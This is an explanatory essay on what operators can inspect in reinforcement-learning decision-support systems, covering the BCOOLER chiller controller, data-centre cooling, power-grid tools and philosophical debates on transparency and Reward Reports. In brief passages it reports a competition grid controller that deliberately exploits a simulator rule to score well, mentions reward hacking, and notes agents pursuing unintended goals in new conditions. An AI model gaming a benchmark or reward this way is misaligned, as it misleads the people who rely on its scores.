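# What operators can inspect in reinforcement-learning decision-support systems

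## How these systems work and what an operator can see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of actions. People define a score, then train the program on actions it tries or on records of past ones, until the actions it picks tend to earn a high score over time. Researchers developed much of the method on board games, but it also suits industrial plants, where the same decision recurs every few minutes and sensors record the results. Some reinforcement-learning systems provide decision support by recommending actions to the people who run a cooling plant, a power grid or an intensive-care ward. The operator is the person who receives a recommendation and can accept, change or reject it.

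An operator can often see the recommendation, the goal the system is currently optimising and the limits on what it may recommend. The step from sensor readings to recommendation is harder to inspect because a neural network carries it out. The network is a long chain of simple calculations that use many unlabelled numbers set during training. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think the stated goal, the limits and a record of test results are enough. Others want to see the predicted consequences of each recommendation, to have a decision rule simple enough to read, or to examine the network itself.

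BCOOLER, a controller for the cooling of large buildings, is one of the few systems of this kind with a public description detailed enough to trace how sensor readings lead to settings. DeepMind and Google built it with Trane, a maker of building equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes its design, down to the size of the network's layers, and reports the results of live tests at two sites.

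### A chiller plant as a learning problem

A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools the air in a large building. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, remove heat from the water, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Most plants run on hand-written rules called the Sequence of Operations. These rules determine when each machine starts and stops and what target value, or setpoint, it gets. Good rules are hard to write because the best combination of setpoints changes with the weather, the number of people in the building and the condition of the equipment.

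Luo and colleagues restate this job in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is the list of sensor readings at one moment, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. The engineers kept 50 of the plant's 176 available measurements. An *action* is a set of 12 settings, including a water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F), the flow through the condenser pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. The *reward* is the score for each five-minute step, which here is the negative of the energy the plant used, so less energy means a higher score. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. A *Q-value* is the system's estimate of the total future reward if it takes a given action now.

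With these terms the task fits on one line. Find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_{t}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \quad \text{and} \quad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. $E$ stands for an average over things nobody controls, such as the weather. The first condition keeps each action $a_t$ between a lower limit $x$ and an upper limit $y$. This is an action constraint, and the program can check it before issuing an action. The second condition limits what happens afterwards. For example, $c_s$ might be the highest reading of a temperature sensor over the coming minutes, and $u$ the highest reading the building's managers will tolerate. Luo and colleagues call this an observation constraint,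 though "outcome constraint" is a plainer name. When the program picks an action, it can only predict whether the outcome will stay within the limit.

In practice, Luo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and cut the look-ahead to 15 minutes, so the network estimates energy as the plant's average power draw over the next three steps. They did this partly because facility managers find a fixed window easier to understand than discounting. An operator who reads "minimise energy" would need to take it as "minimise energy over the next 15 minutes", because a choice that saves power now but uses more power an hour later can still score well.

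### One five-minute cycle

Readings arrive every five minutes, and the controller has about a minute to respond. It starts by listing candidate actions. Even a coarse grid of the 12 settings would give around 10 million combinations, but the controller applies the action constraints as it builds the list, which reduces the number to about 100,000. Most candidates are close to the current settings, so that the controller can make fine adjustments, and a few are further away.

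The program then attaches the 50 current readings to each candidate's 12 settings and feeds the resulting 62 numbers into the network. The network outputs 25 predictions for each candidate. One is for energy, and the other 24 are for quantities under an outcome constraint, such as the highest temperature a certain sensor will show within the window.

BCOOLER in fact contains ten networks. They share one structure, but each starts from different random numbers and receives the training data in a different order. For actions and conditions that occur often in the data, their predictions should lie close together; for rare ones they should scatter. The standard deviation of the ten predictions, written $\sigma$, therefore serves as a rough measure of how far to trust their mean, written $\mu$. The controller uses this disagreement twice. First it discards every candidate that fails

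$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c \le u ,$$

where the subscript $c$ marks a constrained quantity and $\alpha$ is a caution factor that the engineers set to 1. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45°F, and the ten networks predict 44.5°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.8. The sum is 45.3, so the candidate goes, although its predicted temperature is within the limit. Next the controller ranks the survivors by $-\mu_E - \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ stands for energy. That favours actions with a low predicted energy use on which the networks also agree.

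The controller takes the top candidate in 95% of cycles and explores in the other 5%. When it explores, it flips the sign in front of the disagreement, so that uncertainty counts in a candidate's favour, and draws at random from the list, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Exploration provides the varied data needed to train the networks, which the engineers retrain every day on everything collected so far. A full day of operation includes about fourteen recommendations that are partly experiments. The outcome constraints still apply to these recommendations, but an operator could not identify them from the twelve settings alone.

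BCOOLER's policy is the whole procedure of listing, predicting, filtering and ranking. Many other reinforcement-learning systems use a network that outputs the action directly. Luo and colleagues decided against that design because they found it difficult to build a network whose output would satisfy all the constraints at once. As a result, each cycle leaves a list of rejected alternatives, with their predictions, that somebody could inspect. The procedure only partly determines one of the twelve settings, the number of chillers running. Switching a chiller on or off commits the plant for two hours, far beyond the 15-minute window, so the engineers wrote ordinary rules to choose that number.

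The chosen action goes to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and may alter the action before passing it to the equipment. The plant accepts BCOOLER's output only after an operator flips a switch. Control returns to the hand-written rules if the controller breaks a limit by more than the tolerated amount, if no candidate passes the filter, or if the developers or Trane become uncomfortable with the recommendations. Trane's staff therefore accepted or rejected the controller as a whole, rather than approving a recommendation every five minutes.

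### The energy results

The first test site was a university chiller plant that served several campus buildings, and the second was a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted three months. Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rules, so that both ran in similar weather and under similar weekly patterns of use. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours in the same bands of outdoor temperature and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the outcome limits about as often as the rules did, although setting those limits took extensive work with Trane.

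The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the hand-written rules before the test began, so the savings are probably smaller than they would be against an average plant. But both tests fell in the months between warm and cool weather, and BCOOLER saved least when it was hot and demand was high, so the figures may not hold for a whole year. The savings also grew as the test went on. Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks improved with more data and that software fixes and autumn weather may also have helped, but they could not separate the three effects. The 9% and 13% savings are for the networks, search and hand-written rules combined. The networks' share is unknown because the researchers did not have time to switch off parts of the controller one by one.

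### What people wrote down and what training produced

For each site, the engineers keep a *facility configuration* that people can read and change. It lists the sensors whose readings the controller receives, the actions the controller can take, the objective and the constraints. An action constraint can be as short as $a_1 \le 42$, where $a_1$ is the temperature setpoint of one chiller. The engineers drew up 59 action constraints and 24 outcome constraints with Trane and the facility managers.

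Each network holds roughly 840,000 numbers, based on the layer sizes that Luo and colleagues give, so the set of ten holds more than eight million. No single number represents "cold weather" or "chiller 2". Daily retraining also changes the numbers, so a complete description of Monday's networks would be out of date after Tuesday's training.

Engineers use the word "weight" for two unrelated things. A *reward weight* is a number that people choose to set how much one part of the reward counts. A *network weight* is one of the numbers inside the neural network, and training sets it. BCOOLER has millions of network weights but no reward weights, because its reward has only one part. Comfort and safety enter through the constraints. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered in a power-grid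 competition where the organisers chose the weights used for scoring. They score each scenario as 0.8 times an operation score, which reflects costs and blackouts, plus 0.2 times a low-carbon score, which reflects how much of the available renewable energy the controller used. Anyone can see from those two numbers which part the organisers count for more. A 0.8 inside a neural network can't be interpreted this way, because its effect depends on all the numbers around it. Unlike BCOOLER, the competition controller has no learned decision rule and ranks actions by a formula with several hand-chosen weights.

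People also set a few numbers that are neither reward weights nor network weights, such as BCOOLER's caution factor, its 5% exploration rate and its 15-minute window. These numbers can change a recommendation, as the objective can.

| Item in BCOOLER | Can a person read it? | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (12 settings) | Yes | Which settings is the controller putting out now? |
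| Active objective | Yes | What does the search minimise, and over what period? |
| Reward weights | BCOOLER has none; readable in systems whose reward has several parts | How much does one part of the score count against another? |
| Action constraints (59) | Yes | Which settings can the controller never recommend? |
| Outcome constraints (24) | Yes | Which later readings does the search try to keep within limits? |
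| Lists of sensors and actions | Yes | Which measurements can affect a recommendation, and which equipment can it change? |
| Caution factor, exploration rate | Yes, for anyone with access to the engineers' settings | How much does disagreement among the networks count, and how often does the controller experiment? |
| The 25 predictions for each candidate, with the spread among the ten networks | Yes, if the operator's screen displays them | What result do the networks predict for this action, and for the ones the search passed over? |
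| Network weights and the activity they produce | Only as raw numbers | Why do the networks predict this result? (If somebody can interpret the numbers.) |

*Surface-level transparency* means access to the recommendation, the active objective, the reward weights and the constraints, but not to how the network computes. With only this access, an operator could mistake a correct recommendation for an error. For example, BCOOLER recommended a chiller setpoint of 47°F when the water supplied to the building had an upper limit of 45°F. The chiller's own temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, to which the limit applied, so a setpoint of 47°F produced water at 45°F. The networks had learned this offset from the data.

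The objective, the constraint and the recommendation were all visible in this case, but none of them explained the setpoint. The predicted supply temperature would have reassured an operator that the limit was safe without revealing the faulty calibration. Luo and colleagues could explain the setpoint because they had compared the two sensors' records. The objective, constraint and recommendation would have looked the same if the networks had learned something false. This is a real possibility, because an early version of the network ignored the action settings altogether.

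### Cooling systems in the field

Google moved the cooling of its data centres from AI recommendations to direct AI control in two years. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One set predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two further sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended actions would stay within operating limits. When the team turned on the recommendations in a live data centre, cooling energy use fell by 40%.

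At that stage the operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more machines worked better than concentrating it. But Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators also told the developers that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The 2018 system therefore acts directly. Every five minutes it selects actions and checks them against safety limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system then checks them against its own limits. The AI discards low-confidence actions, and operators can leave AI control at any time. Over nine months the system's improvement on past performance rose from 12% to around 30%. The 30% figure compares the plant with its own history, without the alternating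 days and matched weather of the BCOOLER tests, so it is less reliable than the smaller improvements measured in those tests.

Sources disagree about whether Google's data-centre cooling system counts as reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, accepts BCOOLER as a field case but excludes Google's system until a public primary source shows that it is more than predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of possible actions and an optimiser picks among them. However, Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Other Google researchers use the label broadly. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, call their own predictive controller an application of reinforcement learning. The distinction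 is small in any case, because BCOOLER also searches over forecasts, which reach 15 minutes ahead. The label affects how many field cases one can count but makes little difference to an operator, who in both cases faces learned predictions that nobody can work out by inspecting the network.

Reinforcement learning has also saved energy at other data centres. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller, trained in a simulator, that sets how much air flows into the halls. In one pilot region, it cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%. Zhan et al. (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on logged data and then used it to run the air-cooling units of a large production data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14–21% of cooling energy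 and broke no safety or operating limit.

The list of well-documented field cases is still short. Rawat requires a field case to document what the learned part controlled, how it reached production, what the fallback was and how the effect was measured, and finds that many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old data. BCOOLER meets these requirements, though as two live experiments rather than a lasting roll-out. A review of the data-centre literature, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), likewise concludes that deployment evidence lags behind the algorithms, and warns that simplified assumptions about load and occupancy inflate simulated results. Many steps can remain even after a good simulation, as *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test-bed for liquid cooling modelled on the Frontier supercomputer, shows. Its developers plan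 trials on a small physical rig, then a "shadow mode" in which the controller computes actions in a real data centre but only logs them, and then supervised control of some non-critical equipment.

### Power grids: mostly simulation so far

In power grids, reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. The main European effort is AI4REALNET, a research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of just under €4 million (Bessa 2026, *AINETUS*). The project uses one simulator for each sector and studies arrangements ranging from full human control to full AI control. By September 2025, its members had built an operator interface that shows recommendations in context, and had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting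 for period 2*).

AINETUS is the open-source software from the project's electricity work. Its reinforcement-learning agents recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines, either by changing how the lines connect at substations or by shifting output between power stations. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, from the foundation that hosts the software, lists explanations and uncertainty estimates among the core components, on the grounds that opaque recommendations are hard for operators to evaluate. These components would show operators more than surface-level transparency does. But the project is in the foundation's "sandbox" stage, and its agents train in Grid2Op, a grid simulator. The French and Dutch grid operators, RTE and TenneT, are partners, and Bessa's timetable scheduled the components to be integrated on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. One of the two use cases behind the software covers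 the move from simulation to real operation. It includes alerting the operator when poor data rule out full autonomy, according to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. LF Energy's (2026) programme for its September 2026 summit listed a ten-minute slot for AINETUS and a live demonstration by Jendrian (2026) of another reinforcement-learning tool. That tool, which also runs on a benchmark grid, uses masks to block invalid switching actions and displays the proposed remedy in a control panel.

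A controller can score well on a simulated grid partly because of how the simulator works. The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in the AI4REALNET competition got through 189 of 208 test scenarios on a 118-bus network. Part of its method exploits a competition rule under which the simulated attacker abandons an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service. The controller deliberately keeps selected lines disconnected to trigger this rule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this, and the rule would not apply to outages caused by a storm.

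Some grid control rooms already use AI, though the published accounts do not identify the tools as reinforcement learning. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* cites GridOptions at TenneT as one of the first such tools, and describes the communication as one-way, from the tool to the operator. At Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, a tool called Optimizer advised operators on buying the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. Operators were sceptical of it and hardly used it, partly because it took up so much of their time, and the company at one point brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that Swissgrid then turned the tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. It now activates the reserve power by itself, and operators regularly check the results. Google's operators had asked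 for much the same change for much the same reason.

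## The view that stated objectives, constraints and test results are enough

Swissgrid's operators now check what their system has achieved instead of judging each recommendation. Several philosophers and computer scientists defend a similar general principle, that people can justify and oversee a system whose workings they cannot read as long as they know its purpose, its limits and how well it has performed in tests. They give different reasons, and some ask for more information than an operator's screen usually shows.

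### Levels of description

Most of these arguments assume that people can describe one system at several levels. In a well-known version, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what an information-processing system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and its physical form. A pocket calculator, for example, adds numbers using a routine that carries digits from column to column, and the routine runs on a silicon chip. Someone who knows nothing about the routine or the chip can still know that the calculator adds, and can check it with a few sums.

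| Level | In BCOOLER | Can an operator read it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the system computes, and why | The objective, the action constraints and the outcome constraints (in other systems, also the reward weights) | Yes |
| By what procedure | Listing, predicting, filtering and ranking; the caution factor and exploration rate; the 25 predictions for each candidate; the network weights | Yes, given access, except for the network weights |
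| In what physical form | The chips that run the program | No, and it rarely matters |

The recommendation and the test results are behaviour, and any description of the system, at any level, has to account for them. Network weights are part of the procedure rather than the hardware, even though people often compare them to brain cells. The same weights would produce the same recommendation on a different chip.

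The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar scheme for explaining and predicting behaviour. We take the "physical stance" towards a system when we use the laws of physics, and the "design stance" when we rely on how it works or what somebody made it to do. We take the "intentional stance" when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, as a chess player does when expecting the computer to protect its queen.

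### Publishing the design

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) use the design stance to explain an algorithm by what it is for, as we would explain the shape of a chair. Under "design publicity", the people responsible for a system publish its goal, how they made that goal measurable, and evidence of how far the system achieves the goal. They also prove that they apply the same system to every case.

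Much of what people could dispute is how developers turn the goal into a measurement. Loi and colleagues imagine a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor trains the system to make as few errors as possible and weights all errors equally, so letting in a terrorist counts as no worse than turning away a fan. A security expert could object to that without knowing anything about the network, but only if the vendor has published the measure. For BCOOLER, "save energy" became "use the least power over the next 15 minutes", and a facility manager could dispute the choice of 15 minutes in the same way.

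The demand for consistency is harder to meet. Loi and colleagues describe a hospital that allots a scarce treatment by lottery but skips the lottery for the head physician's son. That decision is unfair even if the lottery itself is fair. Retraining raises a milder version of the problem because it changes the rule between cases. For high-stakes decisions, Loi and colleagues want the people responsible to announce any such change and justify it by a considerable gain in performance. BCOOLER retrains daily and explores at random, so identical readings can lead to different settings. This hardly matters in a chiller plant, where nobody has a claim to equal treatment, but it would be much harder to defend in intensive care if two patients with the same readings got different doses.

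Loi and colleagues focus on the public, who want to know whether the use of a system is justified at all. They accept that a justified system will get some cases wrong. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, they argue that its decisions are still just if they come from a justified rule that is applied consistently. That may satisfy a regulator, but operators can still reject a wrong recommendation before it does harm, and design publicity does little to help them spot one. Loi and colleagues do not claim that design publicity replaces explanations of individual outputs.

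Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, makes the stronger claim that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody had reasons for deciding that it was fit for its purpose. If outsiders cannot discover those reasons, Kroll blames the people in charge, who either did not record them or have not disclosed them. Reviewers should ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them. Luo and colleagues answer some of these questions for BCOOLER. They explain why they chose a 15-minute window and why they preferred a search to a network that outputs actions directly, which nobody could have worked out from the network weights.

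Kroll also wants people to measure a system's inputs, outputs and results in use, because documents record only what the designers intended and the world may have changed since. Kroll is wary of explanations for single outputs, because a wrong answer can also come with a plausible explanation and people tend to believe machines. Kroll gives more weight to careful validation and a review of the design process. Where reproducibility matters, Kroll wants engineers to make decisions reproducible, which they can do even for a system that uses random numbers. For BCOOLER, they would have to keep each day's networks and a record of the random draws.

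Kroll makes a good case that people can find out why somebody built a system and how it has performed. But an operator who knows both still doesn't know why the system recommends 47°F this afternoon. Kroll would reply that if the engineers have validated the system properly, the operator may not need to know why, but that reply depends almost entirely on the validation.

### Reward Reports

A Reward Report is a template for this kind of documentation, designed for systems that learn from feedback. The idea appeared in a policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), and Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into six sections:

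- who runs the system, and over what dates the reward applies
- what it optimises, and why learning suits the task better than hand-written rules
- whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions
- how the engineers built the reward, measured its parts and trained the system
- how they tested it, and how far those tests support conclusions about real use
- when they will review the report, and what they have changed so far

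Some of the questions relate directly to what an operator sees. If the reward has several parts, the designers must say how they set the scale of each. They must also list "oversight metrics", quantities that people monitor but that are not part of the reward, and explain why they left them out. Another entry covers known cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

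Gilbert and colleagues argue that a report written only at launch goes out of date because retraining changes the system and the system changes its surroundings. Routing apps, for example, helped congest roads in Los Gatos, California, by sending many drivers down the same shortcut. Each Reward Report therefore has a review schedule, a list of events that require an earlier review, and a changelog that records each update and the reason for it.

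BCOOLER's miscalibrated sensor shows how such a list could help. The networks had learned that a chiller setpoint of 47°F produced water at 45°F. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint could produce water at 47°F, above the limit, until the networks learned the new relationship. The objective, the constraints and last month's test results would not change. A Reward Report could name recalibration as a reason to review the system, but only if somebody thought of it in advance.

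Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. They worked with the chatbot's designers on questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline. The Reward Reports project page invited researchers to try out and criticise the template at a conference workshop. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, part of an online course from the AI company Hugging Face, Lambert teaches the method and asks readers to add reports to a public collection. Lambert argues that the public has to document many of the most influential systems because private companies run them with little regulation. But outsiders would have to guess at the designers' reasons, which are what Kroll most wants on record.

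### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues from medicine that proven results can matter more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a general preference for simpler, more readable models over more accurate ones will lead to avoidable deaths.

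London attaches strict conditions. Regulators should approve a system only for named tasks, as they approve a drug for named illnesses. Developers should find out where the system becomes inaccurate and test it against standard care in trials that follow patients forward in time. Hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

London gives the example of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It correctly rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Using that prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have been disastrous. The network's developers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London concludes instead that people should use a system only for the task on which it has been tested.

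That lesson applies especially strictly to reinforcement learning, because a system that recommends actions needs to be right about what those actions will cause, while a diagnostic system can be useful if it only finds patterns. London warns against using patterns to choose treatments until somebody has tested them for that purpose. Accurate predictions on old hospital records would not meet this standard, since a system could learn from those records that asthma patients need less care. BCOOLER's live tests come much closer, because they measured what happened when the plant followed the controller's settings.

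The medical debate remains unsettled. Reviewing the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues for approximate explanations produced after the fact, partly on the grounds that they can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. If so, London's standard would sometimes favour explanation, because what matters in decision support is the combined accuracy of operator and system.

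### The double-standard debate

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold machines to a standard that people could not meet. A judge explains a sentence by citing goals, beliefs and the factors that counted most. We don't ask for an account of the judge's brain processes, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones. The paper cites research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors in similar ways, despite their efforts to be impartial. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an explanation from the intentional stance, in terms of goals and beliefs, should be enough for a machine too. An example is "The controller chose 47°F because it expects this to keep the water within its limit for the least energy." How strictly we check a decision should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes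 it.

Even so, Zerilli and colleagues want systems to show how much each factor influenced a particular decision, or what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. An operator cannot get either from the objective and the constraints.

Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. The demand for more transparency from algorithms could still be justified, even if it stems from this mistake. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so,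 it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because people and AI may both be too opaque, and AI may be easier to improve.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for algorithms and people, partly because, they argue, engineers can inspect and redesign an algorithm far more easily than a brain and so bear more responsibility for what it does. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the system pushed the nose down. The fault that mattered was the dependence on a single sensor, which is left out if we say only that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing.

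The example shows that the intentional stance can be too shallow, but not that anybody needs to read a neural network. Reliance on one sensor is a design choice of the kind that Kroll wants engineers to document and reviewers to question, so the example supports publishing more of the design.

Their other argument concerns networks whose workings match no human concept. Suppose an image classifier relies on a quantity such as

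$$x_1^{7}\cdot\frac{1}{x_2^{3}}\cdot x_4\cdot\sqrt[3]{x_5},$$

where each $x$ is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the intentional stance does not apply and that only a design explanation is left. This seems too quick. On Dennett's account, we may attribute a belief to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not we can find the belief inside. People can predict a chess program from its aim of winning without naming anything it calculates along the way. BCOOLER's networks also output predictions of energy use and temperature, so an operator could know what they predict without understanding the steps before.

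The argument is stronger when behaviour stops fitting the goal. The early BCOOLER network that ignored the action settings could not distinguish an efficient setting from a wasteful one. An operator who explained its choices as attempts to save energy would have been wrong, and engineers would have had to examine how the network worked. Even then, a general account of its layers and training would not explain a particular recommendation.

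Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible with reasonable effort, so much of the remaining dispute is about how much effort that takes. Interpreting a large network takes a lot of work, where it is possible at all. Testing one is easy by comparison, because engineers can run it on a million invented situations, which they could never do with a human operator. There is a good case for testing machines more strictly than people, even if nobody can interpret them.

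### The two assumptions

The view depends first on the system's behaviour following the stated objective. A system that did well on that objective in training can still depart from it in new conditions, and researchers have found trained agents that competently pursued a different goal in such conditions. BCOOLER's design reduces this risk because its program explicitly ranks actions by predicted energy use, so the main risk is that the predictions are wrong. A network that outputs actions directly has no such step, and after training it may not use the objective in its calculations at all.

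The second assumption is that the tests cover the conditions of use. Suppose a controller has the same independent chance $p$ of making a dangerous recommendation on each day. The chance of $n$ days without one is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that $n$ clean days leave plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

In each BCOOLER test, the controller ran for about 45 days. If all 45 had been danger-free, $p$ could still be as high as 6%, or about one day in 16. Lowering that upper limit to one day in 1,000 would take about 3,000 danger-free days, or more than eight years. Even then, the limit would apply only to an unchanged controller in similar weather, but BCOOLER retrained every day and ran in mild months.

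A few months of tests can therefore establish an average energy saving but provide little evidence about rare dangers. People who hold this view have to rely on the constraints to prevent those. If the program checks an action constraint correctly, the constraint holds even if both assumptions fail, because the check does not involve the networks. An outcome constraint gives weaker protection because the program applies it to the networks' predictions.

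## The view that each recommendation needs its predicted consequences shown

An operator who knows a controller's objective, limits and test record still has to decide whether to accept each recommendation. The objective is little help, because it is the same whether the recommendation is good or bad. Some researchers therefore want the system to show operators the predicted consequences of the recommended action and of the alternatives.

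*CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) gives an example from video streaming. A controller picks the picture quality for the next few seconds of video, balancing a sharp picture against the risk that playback stalls. It chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in a second with almost the same recent history. LIME, a common tool that picks out the inputs with the most influence on an output, listed the same inputs for both situations and both choices, so it could not explain the difference. The predicted consequences did explain it, because high quality carried a large expected penalty for stalling in the first situation and none in the second.

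### Splitting the predicted reward

A Q-value combines everything the system expects into one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. Normally a program adds up the parts of the reward at each step and trains the network on the sum. In reward decomposition the network receives a vector, which is a list with one number for each part $c$, and it learns one Q-value per part:

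$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_{c,t}\;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

This is the predicted total of part $c$ alone if the system takes action $a$ now and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{c} r_{c,t}\right] = \sum_{c} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The parts add up exactly to the number that the system uses to rank actions. Any reward weights are already multiplied into them.

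The sum is only correct if every part assumes the same later actions. An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, doesn't meet this condition because it moves each estimate towards $r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state, as though every later action would be chosen to maximise part $c$ alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the next action with the best total, $a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a')$, and then move every part towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^{+})$. They proved that these estimates converge to the correct values if the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

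They compared the methods in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, where they could calculate the true values. Their own method came close to those values. The agent trained with the older method stopped right below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. The cause was visible in its separate Q-values, which predicted both the treasure and some gold for every move that kept the game going. Each estimate assumed that the agent would go on to collect that reward, but it collected neither.

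In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the separate values exposed two other faults that a single total would have hidden. Near the landing pad, almost all of the difference between actions came from "shaping" rewards, small bonuses that designers add to speed up learning, although one would expect the risk of a crash to decide which engine to fire. The researchers also found positive predictions for penalties that can never be positive, and traced them to the software that adjusts the network during training. But they were experts debugging their own agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested whether other people can use such figures, in a study with 124 participants.

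### A grid example

Rewards in grid simulations divide naturally into parts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini describe a benchmark that scores a controller for keeping the grid running, avoiding overloaded lines and keeping costs down. Suppose a similar system has to relieve an overloaded line. It compares redispatch, which means paying power stations to change their output, with switching a line so that power takes another route.

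| Predicted total | Overload | Cost | Switching wear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line switching | −5 | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| Redispatch | −2 | −6 | 0 | −8 |
| Difference | −3 | +5 | −1 | +1 |

The system recommends switching by a margin of one point, because switching's advantage of 5 on cost outweighs disadvantages that total 4. The bottom row is a *reward difference explanation*, a term from Juozapaitis and colleagues. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, it consists of the differences $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$, usually drawn as a bar chart.

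An operator who saw only the sums, −7 and −8, might think the two remedies were nearly equivalent. The parts of each sum show that switching saves money by leaving the line more heavily loaded. An operator who expects a storm could reasonably reject switching for that reason. The margin is also so narrow that the ranking would reverse if the overload from switching turned out more than one point worse than predicted.

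Some rewards have ten or more parts, and a chart with that many bars is hard to read. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the parts needed to justify the choice. First add up the disadvantages of the recommended action:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c| .$$

The next step is to add up its advantages, starting with the largest, until the sum exceeds $d$. The advantages added form the set $\text{MSX}^{+}$. Here $d$ is 4, so the cost advantage of 5 is enough on its own.

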